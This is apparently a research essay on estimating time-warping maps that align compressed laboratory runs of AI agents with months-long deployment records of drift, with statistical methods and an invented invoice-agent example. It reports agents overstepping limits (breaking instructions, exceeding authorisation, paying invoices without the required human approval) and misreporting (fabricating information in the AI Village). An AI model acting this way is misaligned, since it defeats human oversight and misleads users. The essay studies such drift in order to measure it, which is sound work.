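# Estimating time-warping maps between compressed and real AI drift trajectories

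## Two records of drift on two clocks

A time-warping map, or warp, is a function that matches moments in one record to moments in another when the two records follow similar processes that ran at different speeds. Statisticians use warps to compare children who reach puberty at different ages, and speech researchers in the 1970s used them to match sequences of spoken sounds. Both records here concern AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. One record comes from a deployment in which an agent works for months, and the other comes from a laboratory run that compresses a comparable history into hours or days. To check whether the laboratory run reproduced the deployment accurately, an analyst has to decide which laboratory moment corresponds to which day of the deployment. Often nobody knows the correct match, so the analyst has to estimate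 the warp from the same two records it is meant to help compare, and this causes most of the difficulty.

Many agents keep a memory of notes, summaries and facts that they write in one session and read in later ones. Such an agent can change without retraining because its memory changes. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, describe several ways this happens. Repeated summarising loses details, and similar entries pile up until they crowd out the right one. Both problems grow with the length of the history. Other damage follows particular events, as when a fact changes and the agent goes on using the old value, or when an operator swaps the underlying model and stored knowledge disappears. Biases that build up in memory can also move an agent's behaviour away from its original instructions, which *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) calls *goal drift*.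 In the experiments in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), coding agents tended to break instructions more often as context accumulated. A drift trajectory is a measure of such change, for instance the rate at which an agent breaks an instruction, recorded repeatedly over time.

The main reason to compress a deployment history is that recording one in real time takes too long. By the end of a six-month record, the operator may have replaced the model, and any harm has already happened. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) calls running such histories in real time "prohibitively slow". Its system, built at Apple, gives the agent a simulated clock that runs at normal speed while the agent works and jumps ahead when nothing is going on. A scenario of 40 calendar days took a median of 5.9 hours, with a median speed-up of 162 times. In one closely traced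 run, 70 jumps skipped 39.5 simulated days in 22 real seconds. Laboratory runs also give researchers more control. Zhu and colleagues generate their session histories by program so that they can isolate failures that are hard to disentangle in the logs of a working system. Such runs still cost money. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), which replays weeks of real news and market data to agents, left out the more powerful models of a family whenever the cheaper ones had already used up $20 in a single run.

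### Why the compression factor may be unknown

The compression factor is the number of units of deployment time that correspond to one unit of laboratory time. In some fields engineers already know it. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week. At 112 loads a week, fourteen times as many, the median life drops to roughly ten months. This calculation holds only if each load wears the bearing by the same amount however quickly the loads come. Engineers call this condition reciprocity, and it can fail. A toaster has to cool between uses for the test to be valid, and some photocopier parts last for more cycles when the machine prints faster.

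It is unclear what corresponds to load for an agent. The figure of 162 relates simulated calendar time to real hours, which leaves open whether a simulated workday, with its eleven or twelve rounds of work, changes the agent as much as a day in a real office does. Drift might depend on the number of days, sessions, or tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), or mainly on changes to the agent's memory. These measures can differ widely. Jung and colleagues put different agents through the same timeline of 346 rounds, and the total ranged from 16 million to 625 million tokens, depending on the model and the software around it. Even with one model, GPT-5.4, the range was 16 million to 130 million. If drift depends on tokens, two agents may be at very different stages of drift after the same month.

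Counting sessions doesn't help much, because sessions vary widely in how much they contain. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected 4,265 coding-agent sessions from 43 developers. The median session contained 25 tool calls, while the 99th percentile was 1,438. About one session in ten included at least one compaction, a step in which the software replaces a long history with a summary. If compactions are what degrade memory, the other nine may hardly matter. It's also unclear what counts as a session. The log in *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) covers one heavy user of a coding agent over about four months. It holds 857 sessions, but the user talked directly to the assistant in only 59 of them, and most of the others were subtasks handed off by a main session. That is about seven sessions a day if all of them count, or one every two days if only the direct conversations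 do. The project in *Codified Context* (2026), which used a different definition and involved different work, logged 283 sessions in 70 days, or four a day.

There may also be no single conversion factor. Escobar and Meeker consider a material that degrades through two chemical reactions at once. Heat speeds up both, but not equally, so the relation between time in the hot test and time in normal use is a curve, and no constant converts one into the other. The same could easily be true of an agent. Packing half a year of sessions into an afternoon speeds up the degradation from repeated summarising, but facts about the outside world don't go out of date any faster unless the experimenter arranges for that too.

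### The warp, and what it can remove

Write x(s) for the value of the laboratory curve at laboratory time s, and y(t) for the value of the deployment curve at deployment time t. A warp is an increasing function h that gives, for each deployment time t, the corresponding laboratory time h(t), so that

y(t) ≈ x(h(t)).

At time t, the deployed agent behaves as the laboratory agent did at time h(t). Marron, Ramsay and colleagues (2015) use the same relation in *Functional Data Analysis of Amplitude and Phase Variation* to match a curve to a template, and they normally expect h to be smooth and strictly increasing. A strictly increasing h can speed up or slow down the laboratory history but cannot reverse it, so events stay in order.

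The simplest warp is h(t) = t/c, where c is the compression factor. If three days of deployment correspond to one laboratory session, then c = 3 and day 90 corresponds to session 30. The slope of the warp is the local rate, the amount of laboratory time that corresponds to one unit of deployment time at that moment. In this example the rate is constant at a third of a session per day, but it can also vary. The agent in *Springdrift* (2026) was deployed for 23 days and ran on 19 of them. If an agent of that kind changes only while it runs, its local rate falls to zero on the idle days and recovers afterwards. Strictly, a slope of zero breaks the rule that h must increase, but Marron and colleagues note that one can widen the definition to allow flat stretches. When the local rate varies, a single compression factor is at best an average.

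A timing difference between two curves is one that a warp can remove. Statisticians call it phase variation. A height difference, or amplitude variation, is a difference in the curves' values that remains once their timing is matched. Growth records show both. Girls reach puberty at 11.7 years on average, some well before and some well after, and the growth spurt also varies in amplitude, being stronger in some girls than in others.

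The same gap between two drift trajectories can often be read as a difference in either height or timing. Suppose two trajectories are parallel straight lines, both climbing by 0.01 a day, with one 0.05 above the other. One analyst may call this a height difference of 0.05, while another may call it a timing difference of five days and slide one line along until it lies on top of the other. The lines fit both readings equally well. Marron and colleagues make this point with lines of equal slope, and again with the weather in Montreal, where it seems to be a matter of intuition whether spring came late in a given year or the year was just cold. They conclude that the division between phase (timing) and amplitude (height) depends on the application and on the goals of the analysis. This is a problem for agents, because whoever is responsible for a deployed agent would need to respond quite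 differently if it is on a slower clock than if it is a different case from the one in the laboratory.

There is also noise, the scatter that would appear even if two runs had the same underlying process and the same clock. Part of it comes from testing an agent on a limited number of tasks, and adding tasks reduces only that part. Jin and colleagues found that, on every task, the largest share of the variation in their agents' scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same model in the same set-up. Some of those differences concerned single decisions, while others came from habits that lasted through a run, such as sleeping too long or forgetting the instruction. They count these lasting habits as a real difficulty of long-lived tasks and not as evaluation noise, which is fair if the aim is to grade agents. But for someone with only one laboratory curve and one deployment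 curve, the habits act like noise that can push a whole stretch of a curve up or down, so that it looks like a feature.

### An invented example

The agent and all the numbers in this example are invented. A company has an agent that pays invoices, with a standing instruction to ask a person before paying anything above a certain limit. From time to time, engineers copy the agent, give the copy a batch of test invoices, record the share of large ones it pays without asking, and delete the copy. That share is the drift measure, which starts at 0 and could reach 1. Testing a copy leaves the original undisturbed. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) probes coding agents in this way.

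The compressed run lasts 60 sessions and follows

x(s) = 0.6(1 − e^(−s/20)).

The laboratory curve climbs quickly at first, then flattens towards a ceiling of 0.6 and ends at 0.570. The table compares it with three possible 180-day deployments under the warp h(t) = t/3. Deployment A follows the same curve at three days per session. Deployment B rises linearly from 0 to 0.570. Deployment C rises linearly to 0.45 by day 90, then falls linearly to 0.30 by day 180.

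| Deployment day | Laboratory session | Laboratory curve | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.095 | 0.150 |
| 60 | 20 | 0.379 | 0.379 | 0.190 | 0.300 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.466 | 0.466 | 0.285 | 0.450 |
| 120 | 40 | 0.519 | 0.519 | 0.380 | 0.400 |
| 150 | 50 | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.475 | 0.350 |
| 180 | 60 | 0.570 | 0.570 | 0.570 | 0.300 |

Deployment A fits exactly on every day, including those not in the table. Substituting t/3 for s gives x(t/3) = 0.6(1 − e^(−t/60)), which is the formula for A, so A and the laboratory run differ only in timing. Escobar and Meeker use a curve of the same form for simple chemical degradation, where a higher temperature multiplies the rate in the exponent and so acts like a change in the units of time.

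Deployment B agrees with the laboratory curve on the first day and the last, so a check of the endpoints alone would pass it. In between it falls short by

0.6(1 − e^(−t/60)) − 0.570t/180.

This gap is widest where the two curves climb at the same speed, that is, where 0.01e^(−t/60) = 0.570/180, which gives t ≈ 69. On that day the laboratory curve stands at 0.41 and B at 0.22, a gap of 0.19. Whether this gap is detectable depends on the noise. If each value is estimated from 100 independent test invoices, the standard error of their difference is about 0.064, and the gap is three times that. With only 20 invoices each, the standard error is 0.14 and the gap could well be due to chance.

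Deployment C comes close to the laboratory curve around day 90 and then diverges, ending 0.27 below it. No other increasing warp h can make the two match, because the laboratory curve rises throughout, so x(h(t)) must too, while C falls for three months.

Deployment B never falls, so a warp that is free to bend can match it to the laboratory curve exactly. The bend even has a plausible explanation. Perhaps the company was quiet in the spring and busy by late summer, so the sessions came faster and faster, and B is the laboratory curve on an uneven clock. In that case the ceiling of 0.6 applies to the deployment too, and drift has little further to rise. But suppose instead that the clock ran evenly at three days per session, and that whatever made the laboratory agent level off is missing from the deployment. B then differs in kind from the laboratory curve, and if the line continues, it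 will cross 0.6 about ten days after the record ends. For every method of estimating a warp, we therefore need to ask whether it would reveal this difference or hide it by making B fit.

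## What recorded AI drift looks like

Real drift curves are less smooth and less complete than those for the invented invoice agent, which limits how well any method can estimate a warp. With few time points, most of the warp is guesswork. Noise makes it harder to match a moment in one trajectory to a moment in the other. Only a rising or falling curve carries information about timing. If an agent breaks a rule in 2% of cases from the first day to the last, every warp fits its record equally well. A sudden break, such as a change of model, may mark one moment exactly, or it may end one trajectory and start another.

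Almost all the repeated measurements of agents that researchers have published so far come from laboratories.

### Memory that fades over sessions

The most thorough of these records comes from AgingBench, a benchmark that Zhu and colleagues released in May 2026 and have since revised. It measures how well an agent remembers what a user has told it as the number of sessions grows. A program writes a timeline of 50 to 200 dated sessions, each an ordinary conversation with a few planted facts. In one timeline, the user mentions in session 1 that their library membership number is 46912. They mention an uncle's number in session 14 and a cousin's in session 61, and the agent has to keep giving the right number. The benchmark covers six scenarios, ten memory systems and six models, in more than 400 runs.

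Each of the four mechanisms of decline has its own score. The compression score is the share of planted facts lost from memory by the last checkpoint. The interference score is the drop in accuracy on facts that are still in memory. Revision concerns facts that change, such as the user's coworking space, which changes 40 times in one timeline. Its score is the share of questions about these facts that the agent answers with the wrong version. Maintenance covers losses that follow an operation on the agent itself.

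In the main experiments, the agents answer the questions at ten checkpoints between sessions 8 and 50, on 18 timelines for nearly every combination of memory system and model. The program introduces all the fixed facts in the first eight sessions, so the curve shows only how later sessions affect them.

The shape of that curve depends heavily on the memory system. With the whole history in its context, the model gpt-6-luna answered 94% of the fact questions correctly at session 50, down six points from session 8. With a memory that stores and searches the raw conversations, its accuracy fell 37 points to 62%. With a memory that repeatedly condenses its contents, it ended at 2%. The shape also depends on the model. The older gpt-4o-mini fell from 93% to 8% even with the whole history in its context. A laboratory run that uses a different memory system from the deployment may therefore produce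 a nearly flat curve while the deployment declines steeply, a mismatch that no time warp can correct.

The wording of the summarising instructions can change how fast an AI drifts. In shorter runs from the first version of the benchmark, eight models with a careless summariser lost half their recall of paper facts after five to eight sessions. With more careful instructions, two of the four models that Zhu and colleagues tested never lost half. The choice of measure also affects the recorded trajectory. In the same runs, a lifestyle assistant almost never openly violated the user's constraints, but its grasp of the exact values declined, so a record of violations alone would have been nearly flat.

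At session 30, the experimenters swap the model that writes and reorganises the memory for a different one. They keep the existing memory and the model that answers the questions. Some facts would have been lost anyway, so they compare each run with one on the same timeline without the swap and attribute the difference in loss to the swap. When gpt-6-luna took over notes that gpt-4o-mini had been keeping, the share of early facts lost was 21 percentage points lower than without the swap. The opposite swap made it 18 points higher. Systems that search a stored archive lost almost nothing either way. The effects varied widely between timelines, with standard deviations of 30 and 25 points respectively, so a single swap in one deployment could easily appear to reduce or increase the loss.

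### Goals and personas

Goal drift is easier to provoke than to observe in ordinary use, and the usual test puts agents under steady pressure. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund with a fixed goal, such as maximum profit, while news and emails pushed them towards the opposite goal. A run under this pressure had 30 time steps, each representing a quarter of a year. The run therefore covered seven and a half simulated years, but there is no reason to think that the rate of drift depends on simulated time. Over 20 runs per model, agents with a weakly worded profit goal reached drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

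Newer models mostly resist. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with ten runs per model, and every model except GPT-4o-mini stayed at or close to zero for all 30 steps. They also changed the score. If B_system and B_misaligned are the amounts invested in line with the goal and against it at step t, and B_total is the total budget, then drift is

GD(t) = 0.5 − 0.5 × (B_system − B_misaligned) / B_total.

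An agent that holds only the right stocks scores 0, and one that holds only the wrong ones scores 1. The score in the 2025 study added up investments from the start, so a late recovery barely changed it. The new score depends on current holdings and can return to zero. The formula therefore partly determines whether a trajectory ever turns back, which matters a great deal for a warp, and whether it pauses. When the agent makes no investments in a quarter, Menon and colleagues carry the last value forward, which produces a flat stretch that looks the same as one where the warp has stopped time.

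Agents that kept to their goal when working alone did less well when they continued from another model's history. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 steps, then gave its record to another model for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued to drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. Most models varied considerably from run to run.

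In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, coding agents worked through 12 tasks, in ten runs per condition, while comments in the code argued against their instructions. In the clearest case, GPT-5 mini was told to put efficiency before security. Its rate of deliberate violations, as scored by a model judge, rose from 0% at the start to 100% by the ninth task. The curve can't rise after that, so the last tasks give no further information about timing. Haiku 4.5 never broke the same instruction. Grok Code Fast 1 broke it at every step in one run and never in the other nine, so its average curve is flat at 10%, although no single run had that rate.

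Persona drift is a change in an agent's manner. For example, a coding assistant that disclaims preferences in a fresh chat may name a favourite programming language after a long session. Ding and colleagues measured this drift on 57 real coding sessions from 29 donors. They cut each session's history at several points, gave a model a stretch of it and asked an unrelated question. Another model then scored the reply from 0 to 3 for how well it kept to the usual assistant manner. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of equal length. On one session of 9,643 agent steps, with 12 measuring points for nearly every model, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 below their controls. All 23 models were reading the transcript of a Claude agent, so these scores show the effect of reading a long history, which may differ from the effect of an agent's own work.

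Across the whole collection, the shift was already present at the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints and declined mildly afterwards. In the 9,643-step session, some models shifted almost at once and others after tens of steps, so evenly spaced checkpoints miss most of the information about timing. The average change across 169 compactions, which had looked like natural breaks, was only −0.03, within the margin of 0.08 that Ding and colleagues had set in advance as negligible.

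The size of the drift is less certain than its shape. The main judge model put the average gap at 0.165, but the averages from five judges disagreed in sign. If one judge scores the laboratory run and another scores the deployment, the two drift curves may differ in height for reasons unrelated to the agents. Drift also varies between models, and the newest are no more uniform than older ones. In tests from September 2026, Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 by almost nothing.

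Noise can be small when results are averaged over many short tasks. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measures how often agents exceed what a user has authorised, and the standard deviation across four repeated runs was below 0.02 for every model. But these are overall rates for each model, not curves over weeks or sessions. Long runs could be noisier because early chance events have more time to affect what follows.

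*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) simulates 847 workflows spanning 3 to 18 months. The months are "equivalent timeframes" within the simulation, and even the labels for correct answers are synthetic. Drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and the decline speeds up over time. These figures are projections from a model of drift, so they can't supply the long curves missing from deployment records.

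### Records from real use

Deployments produce many logs but few repeated tests. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that teams in 75% of its case studies evaluated their agents without a benchmark set, relying on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. These methods can reveal that something has gone wrong, but they don't repeat the same measurement months apart. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a persona-drift detector for working agents whose developers had not yet run a long-term study on real user traces, partly because the only users were themselves and one small private deployment.

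The best-known long record is the AI Village, in which the research initiative AI Digest gives agents computers, internet access and a shared chat, and lets anyone watch. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* is Kozobarich's account of following its daily runs as an outside field observer. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that 19 models worked on 16 goals from April to December 2025, from raising money for charity to playing chess. Each model had a single persistent instance with its own memory.

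Nine months of nearly daily work is about as long a record as estimating a warp would require, but almost everything else changed during that time. The goal changed every one to four weeks. Four agents ran for two hours each weekday in the spring, and ten ran for four to five hours in the autumn, so if drift depends on running time, a day in the autumn counts for more than twice as much as a day in the spring. Humans could join the chat at first but not later. The organisers retired some agents, and a retired agent could return with its memory intact.

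No one asked the same agent the same questions at regular intervals, either. The nearest thing to a drift measure is a review of 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning, which found 64 cases where an agent expressed an intent to fabricate information and then did so. Spread over nine months, that would be about seven cases a month across all the agents, too few to plot a curve for any one of them. Tekofsky calls the Village's results "existence proofs" and says they are not controlled measurements. With only one instance per model, she can't distinguish a model's habits from the effects of what that instance happened to write in its memory.

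The Village did repeat one goal, running a second charity drive a year after the first. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) compares the two. The agents were much more capable the second time but raised only $510, against about $2,000 in the first drive. Tekofsky attributes most of the difference to human viewers, who were less excited and could no longer join the chat. The models were also different, so the two totals aren't points on any one agent's trajectory. The second drive did produce a good example of naturally occurring memory drift. Gemini 3.1 had noted some discussion threads to avoid because agents were only talking to themselves there. When its memory was next condensed, the note became a warning about "context collapse within the simulation".

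*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) provides a more controlled record, from five simulated towns of AI agents that ran for 15 days in real time. Four towns used a single model each, and the fifth used a mixture. All five began with the same roles and rules. Some developed stable self-government, and at least one population collapsed entirely. The differences were visible within the first week. Each population had only one town, so we don't know how far two towns with the same model would have diverged.

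### No estimated warp so far

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to estimate a warp between a compressed run of an AI agent and a deployment record. Zhu and colleagues describe the step before that, checking their mechanisms of decline against production data, as still open.

The closest related work is *TRACER* (2026), a method for training programs that simulate human users in conversation. A simulated user may follow the same course as a real one at a different pace, which a strict turn-by-turn comparison would unfairly penalize, so the method uses dynamic time warping to match the two sequences of intentions. Like the AI drift problem, this compares an artificial record with a real one, but it measures time in conversation turns and tracks the user instead of the AI. Engineers also write about accelerated testing of agents, but in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*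 (2026) the term means testing under harsher conditions, such as corrupted memory and deliberately injected faults. How many days of ordinary use such a test corresponds to remains a separate question.

### What the records allow

| Record | Points in time | Repeats | Shape | Breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 10 checkpoints over 42 sessions | 18 timelines in most cases | Flat to steeply falling | Model swap at session 30 |
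| Menon and colleagues | 30 steps, or 10 after a handover | 10 runs | Mostly flat; mixed after a handover | Handover at step 30 |
| *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* | 12 tasks | 10 runs | Flat, or rising, in one case to 100% | None planned |
| Ding and colleagues | 10 evenly spaced checkpoints per session | 57 different sessions | Early shift, then mild decline | Compactions, with little effect |
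| Tekofsky | No regular test | One agent per model | Unknown | Changes of goal, hours and company |

Recorded points have errors, so ten or twelve of them don't place a smooth curve exactly in time, though that many exact points would. The timing error is roughly the error in the score divided by the slope of the curve. For example, the accuracy of gpt-6-luna with the memory that searches raw conversations fell by 0.37 over 42 sessions, or about 0.009 a session if the decline was steady. The fall varied between timelines with a standard deviation of 0.15, so a history that ends 0.15 above or below the average looks about 17 sessions early or late. Averaging over 18 timelines reduces this error to about four sessions. A laboratory can do that averaging, but an operator with one deployed agent has only one history and is left with the 17-session error.

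Deployment records are also unfinished. Ding and colleagues place their ten checkpoints at equal fractions of each session, so the midpoint of a session with 28 user turns lines up with the midpoint of one with 2,484. This already warps time by a different fixed factor for each session, and it works only because each session has ended. But an agent still at work after five months may be halfway through its decline or nearly at the end of it. Forcing its latest day to match the last laboratory session would assume how far the decline has progressed, which is what the map is supposed to estimate.

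Model replacements disrupt long records the most. The new model inherits the old one's memory, and it may recover, keep drifting or lose facts that the old one would have kept. A laboratory can run a copy of the agent without the replacement for comparison, but an operator normally has only the record of what happened. A dated replacement can help align two records, but the stretches before and after it are separate trajectories, and each may need its own warp. An operator who tests an agent monthly and changes its model twice a year has about six measurements per stretch.

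An operator could avoid some of this by saving a copy of the agent's memory and context every week and later putting the same questions to all the copies, much as Ding and colleagues did with donated sessions. That would add time points and allow repeated tests at each one, provided the original model was still available. But the data would still come from a single agent's history, and six noisy points from one history can hardly support a warp with more than one or two adjustable parameters.

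## Stretching time by a fixed factor

The simplest methods treat deployment time as laboratory time multiplied by a constant, sometimes with one further adjustment, and fit the constant that brings the two curves closest together.

### Four simple warps

The fixed stretch, h(t) = t/c, has one unknown, the compression factor c. If the agent sat idle before its work began, an analyst can add a delay d:

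h(t) = (t − d)/c for t > d, and 0 before that.

A negative d describes an agent that already had some history when the record started.

A power of t lets the local rate change as the deployment goes on:

h(t) = a·t^p.

With p = 1, this is the fixed stretch. With p = 0.5, four times as many days correspond to twice as many sessions, which might suit an agent that takes in most of its new material in the first weeks. With p above 1, later days correspond to more sessions than early ones.

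Marron and colleagues describe another bend with a single parameter, which they take from work by Kneip and Ramsay in 2008. For a deployment of T days and a laboratory run of S sessions, it becomes

h(t) = S(e^(βt) − 1)/(e^(βT) − 1).

This warp always takes day 0 to session 0 and day T to session S, and β controls what happens in between. If β is positive, the laboratory clock starts slowly and speeds up, and the local rate on the last day is e^(βT) times the rate on the first. If β is negative, the clock slows down. As β approaches zero, the warp becomes a straight line. One can also turn the formula round to find the day that corresponds to a given session s:

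t = (1/β) ln(1 + s(e^(βT) − 1)/S).

Marron and colleagues bend the time warp in opposite directions for a girl whose growth spurt came at about nine and a girl whose spurt came at about 14. Both girls had finished growing by the end of their records. When an agent is still at work, the analyst has to estimate both the bend and S.

### Estimating the factor

Suppose the operator tests the deployed agent on days t₁ to tₙ and gets the values y₁ to yₙ. For any trial value of c, the laboratory curve gives a prediction x(tᵢ/c) for each of those days. Least squares chooses the c that minimises

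SS(c) = Σ (yᵢ − x(tᵢ/c))².

Since c is the only unknown, the analyst can try a few hundred values and keep the best. The main problem is that small values of c match late days to sessions beyond the end of the laboratory curve. If c = 2, day 180 corresponds to session 90, but the run in the invoice example stopped at session 60. Leaving such days out makes small values of c look better than they are, because fewer errors enter the sum. The analyst should compare all values of c on the same days, or extend the laboratory curve with a formula, which may be wrong.

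When the measure is a share, such as 47 invoices out of 100, likelihood is a better guide than least squares, because shares near 0 or 1 are less noisy than shares near a half. If the agent pays kᵢ out of nᵢ large invoices without asking, the quantity to minimise is

D(c) = −2 Σ [kᵢ ln x(tᵢ/c) + (nᵢ − kᵢ) ln(1 − x(tᵢ/c))].

A plot of D against c looks like a valley, and the estimate is the value of c at its lowest point. The values of c at which D is within 3.84 of its minimum form an approximate 95% interval (3.84 comes from the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom). If there is a second unknown, such as a difference in height, the analyst re-estimates it for every trial value of c before plotting D. The plot is then called a profile and the interval a profile interval. If the bottom of the valley is flat, the data can't determine c. Sometimes D rises on only one side, and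 then the data give only a lower limit or only an upper limit for c.

Fitting even one free number can hide a real difference. With c = 3, deployment B (the straight line in the invoice example) falls short of the laboratory curve by up to 0.19. But if c is unknown and has to be estimated, least squares on the six monthly values from day 30 to day 180 gives c ≈ 5.7, and the largest gap shrinks to 0.09. With 100 invoices at each check, a standard test of fit would then detect the mismatch only a little more than half the time.

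The exponential bend fits even better. With β = 0.0144, no gap is larger than about 0.03, which is too small to detect with that many invoices. Under this warp the local rate rises 13-fold, from one session a fortnight to almost one a day. The curves can't show whether the rate really rose that way, but the company's records of the agent's workload might.

### When time and height can't be separated

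These calculations assumed that both curves have the same height once their timing is right. That is often doubtful. Easier test invoices, or a stricter judge model, could multiply all the deployment values by some factor A, so that

y(t) = A·x(t/c).

For some shapes of curve, no amount of data can then determine c.

If drift follows a straight line from zero, x(s) = ks, the deployment curve is y(t) = (A/c)·kt. The curve depends only on the ratio A/c, so the same record fits either an agent on a slower clock or an agent with a lower score.

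A power law behaves the same way. If x(s) = k·s^b, then y(t) = (A/c^b)·k·t^b, so the data determine only A/c^b. Even if the curve bends strongly, c can't be estimated separately from A, because stretching a power law in time gives the same curve as stretching it in height.

With logarithmic drift, x(s) = m + k ln s, the stretch gives x(t/c) = m + k ln t − k ln c. The last term doesn't depend on t, so changing c only moves the whole curve up or down. An analyst who allows the two records to have different baselines can't estimate c from such a curve, even if A is fixed at 1.

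Short records have the same problem, because almost any smooth curve is nearly straight at first. The laboratory curve in the invoice example, x(s) = 0.6(1 − e^(−s/20)), is close to 0.03s for the first few sessions. Suppose a deployment has run for 15 days and its drift measure has risen by about 0.01 a day. That fits c = 3 with equal heights, c = 6 with the deployment scores doubled, or c = 1.5 with the scores halved. The predicted values on day 15 are 0.13, 0.14 and 0.12, which are too close to distinguish with 100 invoices, where the standard error is 0.03. By day 180 the predicted values are 0.57, 0.93 and 0.30.

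The table below gives 95% intervals for c when its true value is 3. In each case the operator makes six evenly spaced checks of 100 invoices. The calculation treats the laboratory curve as exact and sets the observed shares to their values on the true deployment curve, so that chance variation doesn't affect the comparison.

| Deployment record | Heights equal | Deployment height unknown |
|---|---|---|
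| 15 days | 2.3 to 4.1 | Below 0.3, with no upper limit |
| 180 days | 2.4 to 3.7 | 1.9 to 5.1 |

The short record is almost as good as the long one if the two curves have the same ceiling. If the ceilings may differ, the short record is useless because it can't rule out even a compression factor ten times too small. The long record still gives an answer, though a rougher one, because it includes the bend and most of the plateau. The laboratory curve reaches half its ceiling at session 13.9, and the deployment curve reaches half its own on day 41.6. Dividing 41.6 by 13.9 gives a compression factor of about 3, whatever the deployment's ceiling is.

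These intervals account only for random variation in which invoices were sampled. A single agent's lasting habits would make real intervals wider. An operator can narrow the intervals by running the same test with the same judge in both settings, because there is then less reason to let A vary.

A delay can be hard to distinguish from other changes on curves as well as straight lines. If a curve approaches a ceiling exponentially, delaying it has the same effect as changing both its height and its baseline. An analyst who leaves the delay, height and baseline free can estimate c from the curvature but can't estimate the delay.

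### Times to an event

Some records of drift consist of dates. An operator with many copies of the invoice agent might note only the day on which each copy first paid a large invoice without asking. These dates give a survival curve S(t), the share of copies that have not yet slipped by time t. The accelerated failure time model applies the fixed stretch to survival curves:

S_deployment(t) = S_laboratory(t/c).

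A copy that would slip at session 10 in the laboratory slips on day 10c in the deployment. Stretching adds log c to the logarithm of every slip time, so an ordinary regression on the log times can estimate c. Copies that have not slipped when the record ends still contribute, because the regression can use the record's length as a lower bound on their slip times.

Survival curves largely avoid the confusion of time with height. They all start at 1, and if every copy eventually slips, they all end at 0, so there is no factor A to estimate. The problem returns if some copies never slip, because the curve then levels off at a height that may differ between the laboratory and the deployment. The method also needs many agents, because a single deployed agent gives only one date, which some value of c will always fit.

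The main alternative is the proportional hazards model, which multiplies the hazard by the same number at every moment. The hazard is the risk of the event at a given moment for those that have not yet had it. The accelerated failure time model instead runs the whole history faster or slower. The two models usually predict different curves, but they coincide when the hazard follows a power of time, k·t^b, because stretching time by c then multiplies the hazard by c^(−(b+1)) at every moment. *Invariant death* (Frank, Ronce and Nee, 2016) derives this case from general principles and shows that adjusting the constants in the formula cancels any stretch of time. An analyst can still estimate c from such data, but can't tell whether the history ran faster or the risk was higher throughout.

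Researchers have begun to apply these models to language models. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) studies conversations designed to confuse a model, and treats the turn at which the model first contradicts itself as the event. Accelerated failure time models performed better than proportional hazards models, whose assumptions didn't hold. Abrupt topic changes greatly raised the risk of an inconsistent answer, while gradual changes were associated with greater resilience. The researchers also built an early-warning monitor on a Weibull model, whose power-law hazard is the one for which the two descriptions coincide. The results concern single conversations, and nobody has shown that they apply to months of drift.

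### Ageing worms

The best evidence on whether changing conditions can stretch a whole process by one factor comes from the roundworm *C. elegans*. It normally lives two or three weeks in the laboratory, and researchers can follow thousands of worms under many treatments until they die. Stroustrup, Anthony and colleagues (2016), in *The temporal scaling of Caenorhabditis elegans ageing*, used automated imaging to record when each worm died. The average lifespan was 40 times shorter at 33 °C than at 20 °C.

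To test whether the treatment only stretched time, the researchers fitted an accelerated failure time model and divided each worm's lifespan by the stretch factor for its group. If it had, the rescaled lifespans would have the same distribution in every group. They checked this with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions.

Survival curves matched after rescaling for many treatments, which act on quite different parts of the worm's biology. Curves for different temperatures matched within two ranges, 19 °C to 30 °C and 30.5 °C to 33 °C. Curves also matched for worms eating bacteria killed by ultraviolet light, worms exposed to moderate doses of an oxidant, and several mutants, including some with defects in insulin-like signalling.

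A further experiment tested the idea of a clock more directly. If heat only speeds up the clock, a few hot days early in life should use up some extra lifespan and then have no further effect, so the survival curve should shift by a fixed number of days without stretching. For a hot period of length τ, the predicted shift is τ(1 − 1/λ), where λ is the lifespan at the hot temperature divided by the lifespan at the normal one. If heat halves the lifespan, 3.2 hot days use up 6.4 days of life, and the worms die 3.2 days early. Stroustrup and colleagues kept worms at various temperatures for 3.2 days and then moved them. From the shifts in the survival curves, they estimated the length of this period as 3.38 ± 0.17 days for worms moved to a cooler temperature and 3.16 ± 0.14 days for worms moved to a warmer one. An agent's record might similarly run a constant number of days ahead after one unusually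 busy fortnight.

Their explanation is that a single quantity r, the state of the whole organism, determines the risk of death and on average declines according to

dr/dt = −k·F(r).

F can be any function, as long as the treatment changes only the rate constant k. In that case r depends on time only through kt, so halving k makes everything take twice as long. The same mathematics would justify a fixed stretch for an agent whose drift had one rate constant, but not for an agent with several causes of drift that compression speeds up by different factors.

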